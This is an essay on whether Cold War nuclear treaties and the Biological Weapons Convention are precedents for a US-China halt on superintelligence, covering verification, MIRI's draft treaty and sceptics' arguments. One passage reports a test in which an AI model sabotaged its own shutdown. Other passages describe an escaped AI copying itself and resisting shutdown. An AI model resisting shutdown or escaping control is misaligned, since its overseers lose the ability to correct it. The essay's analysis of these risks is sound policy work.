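# Cold War arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents for halting superintelligence

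## The question and the two precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union restricted their nuclear arsenals through Cold War arms control agreements while each prepared for war with the other. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which both countries signed in 1972, bans germ and toxin weapons outright. People who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, now cite both precedents as evidence that such an agreement is achievable. They argue that if the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to give up weapons in the middle of the Cold War, the United States and China could halt superintelligence.

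The argument tends to conflate whether rivals can agree to give up a powerful capability with whether they will keep that agreement when no one can check. A government may sign a ban because it intends to comply or because it expects the other side to comply, and outsiders can't tell which from the signature. Showing that rivals can reach an agreement therefore doesn't settle whether they will keep it.

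### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The term covers a single system that outdoes the best biologists, generals and programmers at their own work, but not a program that only beats grandmasters at chess. The American government now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI of any kind. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with the new term in official usage, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". A promise about "SI" in an American document since then may therefore have nothing to do with systems that surpass people.

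A halt is an agreement to stop developing AI towards superintelligence, for a set time or until agreed conditions are met. One version would be a ten-year ban on training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Some supporters have drafted treaties along these lines.

Arms control specialists have long distinguished limitation from renunciation. A limitation caps the number, type or deployment of weapons that both sides keep. New START, the last of the nuclear treaties, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Renunciation means giving up a whole kind of weapon or capability, as the members of the BWC agreed to do with germ weapons. A halt would combine the two. The two countries would keep the AI they already had, much as they kept most of their missiles under the nuclear treaties. But they would renounce any AI above the ceiling, which is unusual in that neither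 side yet has what it would be giving up.

Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it, for example by comparing a rival's declared number of bombers with the number visible on its airfields. States have done this in two main ways. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, such as intercepting signals or using satellites, as the United States did to photograph Soviet missile silos. On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside a country's facilities. Under New START, American teams visited Russian missile bases, chose a missile and counted the warheads on it.

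Both methods work best on objects that have only one purpose. Something is dual use when it has both peaceful and forbidden uses, so possession alone doesn't show which use is intended. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine, for example, can also grow them for a weapon. A photograph therefore reveals much less about the purpose of a vaccine plant than about that of a missile silo. AI poses the same problem because the chips that train a model for drug discovery can also train a more dangerous one.

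### The two precedents

The nuclear agreements began in 1963, with a June agreement to set up a teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, opened for signature in 1968. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. SALT II followed in 1979, though the United States never ratified it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was signed in 1987 and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia and the United States signed the Moscow Treaty in 2002 and New START in 2010. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States withdrew in 2002, the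 INF Treaty ended the same way in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war but not their manufacture. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own biological weapons, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a very large scale. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections, until the effort collapsed in 2001. The convention remains in force and has no end date.

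### What a precedent can prove

People may cite these cases to show that an outcome is possible, that it is likely, or that it lasts. These claims require very different evidence.

Advocates of a halt most often meet the objection that great powers never give up a decisive advantage, so proposing that they do is naive. A single genuine case of bitter rivals renouncing a powerful weapon would refute this objection, which is why advocates need one first. The dispute then becomes whether a proposed case qualifies. Someone who thinks Nixon gave up germ weapons because his generals had little use for them will see the BWC as the disposal of something unwanted rather than an example of rivals surrendering power. Nuclear weapons were plainly powerful, but the agreements on them mostly capped arsenals that both sides kept. An advocate who wants a clean case has to find one in which the capability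 was valuable and the rivals actually gave it up.

Judging how likely a halt is requires a record of past cases, including those where rivals might have agreed and did not. Sceptics can rest their case on likelihood, since they can accept that a halt is possible and still think it a poor bet. Mahmood (2026) makes an unusually strict version of that case in a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. He writes that two states of unequal strength have never concluded an agreement on a strategically critical technology that took away the leader's overall advantage or constrained the other's development. His examples are SALT II, START, New START and the ABM Treaty, all of which set matching caps. This sample is small, covers only one pair of countries and one kind of weapon, and omits the BWC. He also makes a generous exception for a state that accepts a disadvantage because it has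 concluded that it cannot win, so most treaties could be made to fit either the rule or the exception after the fact. Still, it is fair to expect anyone who predicts a deal between unequal rivals to answer his objection.

How likely a treaty needs to be depends on what its advocates are recommending. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end human life may favour attempting a treaty even if it is unlikely to succeed, because the drawbacks of trying are small compared with the danger. A government would need much better odds before holding back its own laboratories in the expectation that its rival would soon sign.

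Showing that an agreement lasts requires evidence about conduct over years. This matters most to those who argue that only a ban that can be checked will hold, since they can accept that rivals sign agreements and still worry about what happens afterwards. The two precedents support opposite conclusions depending on whether lasting means staying in force or being obeyed. The BWC, which has no inspections, has outlived the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START, but it failed almost from the beginning to restrain the Soviet Union's laboratory work. Its survival for half a century therefore does not show that its members kept it.

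Advocates of a halt have to establish this point too, though the length of time is negotiable. A five-year halt needs five years of compliance, but a halt that lasts until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe has no fixed term and would need a more durable precedent. A concealed failure would also harm the side that kept its word, because that side would have stopped while the other continued, and it would find out late or never.

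### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have met three times in 2026, with AI on the agenda each time. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had moved AI to the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that the two leaders shouldn't be counted out either.

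Xi's three-day visit to Washington that month ended with two commitments on AI: a standing dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a channel for each government to alert the other to serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating. The published texts differ slightly. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the American text alongside the Chinese State Council's version, which refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and an AI channel.

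Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The comparison is reasonable, and it shows how modest the step is. The 1963 hotline, which was never a telephone despite its nickname, helped two governments exchange messages in a crisis but restricted no weapon. Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

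A few days later, on 29 September, Trump concluded a separate domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slower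 development, signed and told reporters that the pact was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". China is not a party, and the accord leaves the companies to police themselves while they continue development.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for the third meeting. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology. It also reported that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Another account of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted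 that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described their positions as far apart. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi wanted the technology kept under human control. They nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not explain what he meant by it. His administration uses the term loosely, so he could have been referring to almost any conversation about AI.

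The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, this rule covers use and leaves both countries free to build whatever they like. Neither government has explained how it will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), so for now the promise has no known means of verification.

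The United States and China kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Mahmood, some policymakers in Washington want to extend that lead, which some estimates put at six to twelve months, to as much as two years before negotiating seriously with Beijing. Their theory is that China would then settle sooner to avoid worse terms later.

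As of early December 2026, the two countries have a dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding about military decisions, but no binding agreement to halt or even limit the development of superintelligence. Neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its AI laboratories. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs also awaiting a decision.

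## The case that rivals have given up powerful weapons before

Advocates of a halt think diplomats worked out the methods for negotiating one decades ago, and that only the political will is missing. The United States and the Soviet Union still distrusted each other when a shared fear of nuclear war led them to accept limits on weapons both considered vital. Superintelligence that escaped human control would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so advocates argue that Washington and Beijing also have a shared fear to act on.

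Andrea Miotti, who founded the non-profit ControlAI, proposes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international ban under a "trust but verify" regime like the nuclear one. He considers this difficult but well within the reach of existing statecraft. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, make a broader argument in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They say the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

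The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Aaron Scher described an earlier draft in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025).

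### What MIRI takes from past treaties

MIRI's commentary names precedents for most of the treaty's articles, so a reader can check the claim that nothing in it is wholly new.

| What the draft would require | Main precedents MIRI cites |
|---|---|
| No development of superintelligence | The Non-Proliferation Treaty; a protocol on blinding laser weapons |
| Ceilings on the size of AI training runs | The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty; the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; START |
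| Declarations of where AI chips are | Ship inventories under the Washington treaty; site data exchanged under START |
| Monitoring of chip factories | The INF Treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants |
| Limits on AI research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; safety rules that biologists adopted after a 1975 conference at Asilomar |
| Inspections of suspicious sites | The Chemical Weapons Convention |
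| Force against violators, as a last resort | Sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme; the 1998 bombing of Iraq |

The arms reductions are the best evidence that rivals will accept real losses. START required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, by MIRI's count, and the Washington treaty listed by name the warships that its parties had to scrap. Governments had paid for these weapons and built war plans around them. The INF Treaty went further and banned a whole class of missiles that both sides had deployed. But MIRI notes that people saw these missiles as more destabilising than defensive because they left so little warning time. That perception may have made them easier to give up.

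MIRI's precedent for banning a technology before anyone has it is weaker. It cites the laser protocol, but the article it quotes prohibits only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, not their development. The BWC does prohibit development. Its wording would make it the better precedent, but MIRI doesn't cite it for the ban on superintelligence or for any of the next eleven articles, probably because the BWC has no inspections and MIRI's draft depends on them.

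The precedents for restricting research are weaker still, because none is an agreement between rivals. The Atomic Energy Act made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, but it bound only people under American law. The scientists at Asilomar adopted their rules voluntarily. Both cases show that a society can restrain its own researchers. A halt would also require the United States and China each to believe that the other was restraining its researchers.

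Enforcement raises a similar problem. Iran and Iraq were far weaker than the countries that attacked them, whereas a halt would have to hold between two nuclear powers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They accept that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

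MIRI therefore has some kind of precedent for each part of its treaty, but not for the treaty as a whole. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan requires "unprecedented international cooperation". Scher said in his talk that governments had done such things before "to some extent", and that he was not presenting the treaty as normal or easy. He wanted to rebut the view that regulating AI development is unthinkable, and the precedents are strong enough for that.

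### Fear without trust

The nuclear treaties' provisions for checking compliance leave little doubt that the parties distrusted each other. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation. It required each side to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Under the ABM Treaty, the two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means of verification.

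It is harder to prove that fear led the rivals to negotiate. MIRI modelled its preamble on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, which opens by citing the devastation a nuclear war would bring to all mankind. But a preamble records what governments were willing to declare, and they may have had other reasons to sign, such as saving money or keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

The advocates argue that superintelligence would pose an even greater common danger. According to Scher, nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents, while a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its developers never intended, would kill its owner too. Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat on a halt illusory. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower every government's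 security forces.

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers in an AI race: a country may fall behind, the race may lead to war, or humans may lose control of the technology. When one country falls behind, its rival benefits. In most arms races a country also benefits when its rival's project fails, since a rocket that explodes on its launch pad harms only the country that built it. An AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, however, could copy itself across the internet, resist attempts to shut it down and take resources that people need. It might end up with the dominance that the racing governments had wanted for themselves. The United States would then be in as much danger as if the AI had escaped from an American company. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to want the other's safety research to succeed, and Rendall and colleagues think collaboration on that research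 might work even if other initiatives fail.

This reasoning is also a reply to Mahmood's objection that no treaty has ever taken away the leader's overall advantage. MIRI acknowledges that its draft would cede the American lead in AI. If that lead is towards something nobody can control, the United States would lose little by giving it up.

All of this depends on what governments believe. Both sides share the danger only if superintelligence would escape control, and a country that managed to control it could gain enormously. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative seemed to be losing to an adversary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw the same danger but argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead and then use part of its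 lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use the lead for safety.

People everywhere regard nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as dangerous but don't yet regard AI that way, which Scher lists as one of the differences from earlier cases. By the time the superpowers negotiated over nuclear weapons, the world had seen what one did to Hiroshima. There has been no such demonstration of superintelligence, and if the advocates of a halt are right, it would be too late to negotiate after one.

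### Why the advocates still want inspections

MIRI doesn't count on both governments being certain that superintelligence would destroy its builder. If they were certain, neither would want to cheat, and a halt would need little verification. The preamble to MIRI's draft treaty says the treaty's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties", and the commentary warns that governments may fear cheating even where it would be self-defeating. MIRI uses the shared danger to explain why rivals would sign, and relies on verification to make them comply. The Soviet violation of the BWC isn't a direct counterexample, because the BWC was an unverified ban and MIRI isn't proposing one.

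The draft would have inspectors monitor large concentrations of AI chips, and it would protect and offer asylum to people who report violations. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services. If the treaty's executive council called for an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours.

The council would have to approve each such inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI names as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The web version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is closer to that convention, with a fifteen-member council that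 decides by majority. A veto probably makes the treaty easier for the two powers to sign, but it also lets each block the inspections the other would most need.

Miotti wants verification as well, and argues that the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to make it possible. Rendall and colleagues agree with the advocates about the danger but are less confident in a treaty. They question whether states would accept the monitoring that a halt requires, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

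### How much political will could do

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and say that arms control has usually developed this way.

Support has grown since then. In the autumn of 2025, a public call to prohibit superintelligence won support from Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By June 2026, according to Miotti, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers were calling for binding limits. Bills to ban superintelligence followed in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent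 AI*. That September, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. But a bill is not yet a government's negotiating position, and Trump was still warning against regulation in November.

Even by Scher's account, verification is a problem as well as political will. He said that small data centres would be hard to find and that verifying a research ban was one of the plan's weak points. These problems can themselves reduce political will. A president who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous may still refuse to sign an agreement if American intelligence can't tell whether China has stopped. Greater alarm about superintelligence among American officials wouldn't resolve that doubt and might deepen it.

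### Which failures the advocates admit

An obvious objection to any argument from precedent is that the examples were picked because they succeeded, and Miotti is the most exposed to it. His article *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) sets satellite images of the ozone hole beside the case for a ban, as a threat that the world stopped by acting together. Scher also cites the ozone agreement, but he points out that much less was at stake. He put the market for the banned chemicals at around $10 billion, against a stock market value of $4 trillion for the chipmaker Nvidia alone. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is wide enough to support his point. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti responds to doubts about cooperation with China by saying that people also doubted nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict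 since 1945. The absence of nuclear attacks doesn't show that anyone gave the weapons up, and Rendall and colleagues argue that the long absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent about the risk.

MIRI is much more open about the failures of arms control. In its notes, it acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that North Korea did so after leaving it, and that Iraq defied inspectors in the 1990s. In the web version, MIRI adds that the United States cited Russian violations when it left the INF Treaty. It also observes that the 1963 test ban exempted underground explosions because they were difficult to detect.

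MIRI concludes from these cases that a non-proliferation system may do a great deal of good even if it fails to stop four countries, but a halt to superintelligence could fail completely if even one country evaded it. The draft therefore requires its members to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence anywhere, which is more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

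The Soviet germ weapons programme, the worst failure of all, gets much less attention. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti argues from nuclear precedents and leaves out the BWC. Rendall and colleagues compare international control of AI with 1940s plans to put atomic energy under an international body, and note the obstacles such plans have faced ever since.

Only Scher uses the BWC directly, once as a ban on developing and stockpiling germ weapons and once as evidence that the international community forbids some kinds of research. He grants that past agreements had flaws but never mentions the Soviet violation, so a listener new to the subject would assume that the ban had worked. Mentioning it would have helped his argument for inspections but complicated the argument from shared danger, because the Soviet Union kept developing contagious diseases that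 could have spread to its own people.

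## The case that rivals give up only what they can spare

Sceptics of a halt think governments used these treaties to give up weapons they could manage without. They accept that the United States and the Soviet Union reached real agreements. But they think no rival has given up anything it still expected to win with, and both Washington and Beijing hope to win with AI.

### What the banned weapons were worth

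Germ weapons are the sceptics' easiest example. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls them easy to make but "unpredictable and difficult to deploy", and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. If American commanders thought the same in 1969, Nixon gave up very little by renouncing them. The Soviet Union evidently wanted germ weapons more and secretly kept them, which also fits the sceptics' argument.

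In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, Wu Riqiang, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, describes something similar at the first strategic arms talks. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in exchange for limits on Soviet offensive missiles, when Congress had no plans to pay for a large defence anyway. The United States had flight-tested missiles whose warheads could each strike a different target, and the Soviet Union was about to do so. Neither government planned to give up these multiple warheads, and the 1972 agreements did not restrict them.

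Sceptics expect AI to be much harder to give up than germ weapons because it could bring both wealth and military strength. Germ weapons offered no comparable commercial return. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI for both economic and military reasons.

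*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, including strategic value, ease of verification and the availability of substitutes. Dasdan finds AI the harder case on all eight. For example, a nuclear power that gave up biological weapons still had its nuclear arsenal, but he sees no substitute for AI.

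Dasdan's explanation, which comes from game theory, is that each country does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all stopped. Scher disputes that continuing is better for each country, because he expects superintelligence to kill its builders too. Dasdan's real-world example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But those countries were already fighting, so the example is weak evidence of how rivals at peace would behave.

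The sceptics' claim that AI is too valuable to give up is also mostly about AI in general. A halt to superintelligence would leave both countries much of the commercial and military value of existing AI, so the claim overstates what they would sacrifice, unless one of them is confident it could control superintelligence.

### McGuire's rule

In September 2026, Chris McGuire stated the sceptics' reading of history as a rule in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He had led policy on AI and China at President Joe Biden's National Security Council, and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

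According to McGuire, countries have reached bilateral strategic arms control agreements in only two situations. Either they were already at "overall strategic parity" when they negotiated, or one of them had decided that it "could not win the strategic competition" and was better off locking itself into a disadvantage. Mahmood's column repeats the negative version of this rule, that no arms control agreement between unequal states on a strategically critical technology has made the leader give up its overall strategic advantage, or constrained the trailing state's development and deployment before that state had decided the race was lost.

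The rule covers only bilateral agreements on strategic weapons, so the BWC neither supports nor refutes it. McGuire classes most of the nuclear treaties as deals between equals, though each classification is open to argument. His main example of a country accepting defeat is the INF Treaty of 1987, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the Americans were ahead. McGuire thinks the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed because he had concluded that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

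Neither situation exists in AI today. American laboratories lead, McGuire writes, but China still believes it can overtake them. Both governments want to reduce the risks of AI, but they care more about leading in it. He therefore considers an agreement on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" for now. He concludes that Washington's best chance of a deal that preserves its lead is to first convince China that it can't catch up and should settle sooner rather than later.

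In an earlier article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit in Beijing, McGuire considered three ways to change China's position. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that Beijing kept any agreement. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by tightening the controls, which he called the only responsible choice.

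McGuire estimated that this could widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He wrote that Chinese firms would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and that they made up some of the difference by buying American chips, smuggling them or renting them through the cloud. He argued that closing those routes would leave China so far behind, and so worried about American AI, that it would welcome an agreement placing even modest limits on the United States. China would then comply, in his view, because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish any cheating.

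The plan assumes that a wider gap would lead Beijing to give up. Beijing might try harder instead, especially if it considers leadership in AI as vital as McGuire says it does. The plan would also take time, and American laboratories would meanwhile keep working towards the systems a halt is meant to prevent. The United States would have less reason to stop if it were two years ahead. McGuire's own rule is that no leader has ever ceded its overall advantage, so the deal he has in mind would probably preserve the American lead rather than hold both countries to the same ceiling.

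Washington hasn't fully adopted his advice either. On 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described American technology controls as caught between deal-making with China and strict enforcement, and called a middle path more likely than either.

### Signing in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think China wants an AI treaty for two reasons that should worry Washington. The first is that China intends to cheat. Its leaders know that Americans would largely obey a treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Communist Party could make sure nobody in China obeyed it. The second is that China trails in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

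Dodge and Hochberg compare this with German conduct under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under the nuclear agreements. The German case is a poor example of secret cheating because, as they themselves say, the other parties knew what Germany was doing and lacked the political will to respond. For China's own conduct, they rely mainly on its record with trade agreements. McGuire also says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, but gives no examples. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), published by the same institute, David Trachtenberg makes the broader objection that supporters of arms control wrongly assume Washington, Moscow and Beijing want the same things from it.

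McGuire offers some direct evidence that China hopes to use talks to catch up. The United States sent technical experts to the two countries' 2024 AI safety dialogue to discuss shared dangers, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. This shows what China wanted from the meeting, but not that it would break an agreement it benefited from.

Lewis is more cautious. He writes that China "may be tempted" to negotiate if it thinks talks could hamper American progress. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China always proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A government can gain from such a treaty without cheating.

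Lewis also says that an agreement on AI would require parties who share a perception of the threat and agree that they need to address it, and that there must not be too many of them. His main subject is AI that helps people make biological weapons, but advocates of a halt rest their case on the same need for a shared perception of the threat. He attributes a generation of agreements to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to leaders' memories of the Second World War. McGuire agrees, noting that the superpowers' nuclear talks produced nothing before the crisis and two agreements in the year after it. China has had no such experience. Lewis thinks China worries about AI being used as a weapon but believes it can manage the risk without pausing.

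Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny advanced AI to China and its allies, and to move as fast as possible itself, instead of pursuing a treaty. They argue that a treaty would be unenforceable, partly because current export controls work so badly. In 2025, for instance, Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. But Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on much stricter control of the same chips. If Washington and its allies could achieve that, they would also have a better chance of policing a treaty.

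That discussion is in a part of the article largely written by Anthropic's model Claude, according to a footnote. The same part describes a test by Palisade Research in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow it. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own", so it is incredibly important to control their spread. They don't explain why the United States would be safe from such a system if it built the first one.

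Others dispute how much the United States would risk by slowing down. Ben Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear China will win misjudge what Beijing can do. His title refers to an American error that Wu also recounts. In 1960, US intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would deploy 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles the following year, but satellites showed that it had between 10 and 25. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has enough of a lead to slow its most advanced work, since it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That lead would make early Chinese cheating less dangerous, but it also gives Beijing a reason to suspect any proposal to freeze things as they are.

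### How a weaker power sees the bargain

Some Chinese strategists who have studied the same Cold War treaties regard them as a warning. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall, an American who met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in China, recalls mentioning how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination. His Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists believe that Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the country's decline. This is awkward for his plan, which is modeled on an agreement they consider a mistake.

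The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative Chinese military text, called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers try to protect their advantages. But the book also recognised, War on the Rocks reported, that agreements between Washington and Moscow could serve China by making nuclear war less likely and limiting military spending.

Wu gives the fullest Chinese account of how a weaker power should bargain. He treats arms control as a way to limit an opponent, protect one's own strengths and steer the competition towards areas where one is ahead. He also recounts how Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added demands for on-site inspections to proposals he wanted Moscow to reject. A Chinese negotiator who knows that story could easily suspect a similar motive in an American demand to inspect data centres.

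Inspections can also hurt the weaker side more. China protects its smaller nuclear force by hiding and moving it, so Wu argues that inspections like those between the United States and Russia would weaken its deterrent. He still wants China to publish the approximate number of its warheads, join regular strategic dialogues and prepare its own arms control proposals early so that it enters any negotiation with an advantage. He also thinks the superpowers had a real shared interest in avoiding nuclear war, which he says they came to recognise through crises and years of talks. In *View From Beijing*, Tong Zhao (2020) likewise expected effective nuclear arms control with China to require confidence-building steps by the United States.

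China's nuclear record is the best available check on McGuire's prediction that a wider gap would make Beijing negotiate. When Trump proposed three-way nuclear arms control in 2019, China refused because its arsenal was so much smaller, and told the United States and Russia to make further cuts first. Wu expects China to join some form of arms control eventually, as its power grows. Both suggest that China becomes more willing to negotiate as the gap narrows. The comparison with AI is limited, because a small nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack still deters one, while a country far behind in AI might have no equivalent protection.

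Chinese commentators are similarly suspicious of American calls to slow AI. After Amodei and other American executives proposed slowing down in September, Qi (2026) reported the commentators' response in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that when it gets harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". Dodge and Hochberg attribute the same motive to China. The suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. But the *Global Times* doesn't dismiss the danger itself. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reported Chinese experts' view that even the winner of an AI race couldn't escape the risks.

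In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. They call this trade "throttling for pacing" in their subtitle.

Like McGuire, Goldstein and Salib would use American leverage, but to seek a different kind of deal. McGuire wants China to accept that it has lost, and Goldstein and Salib think it never will. If they are right about China and McGuire is right about history, an agreement would have to wait until the two countries reach parity or be an exception to his rule.

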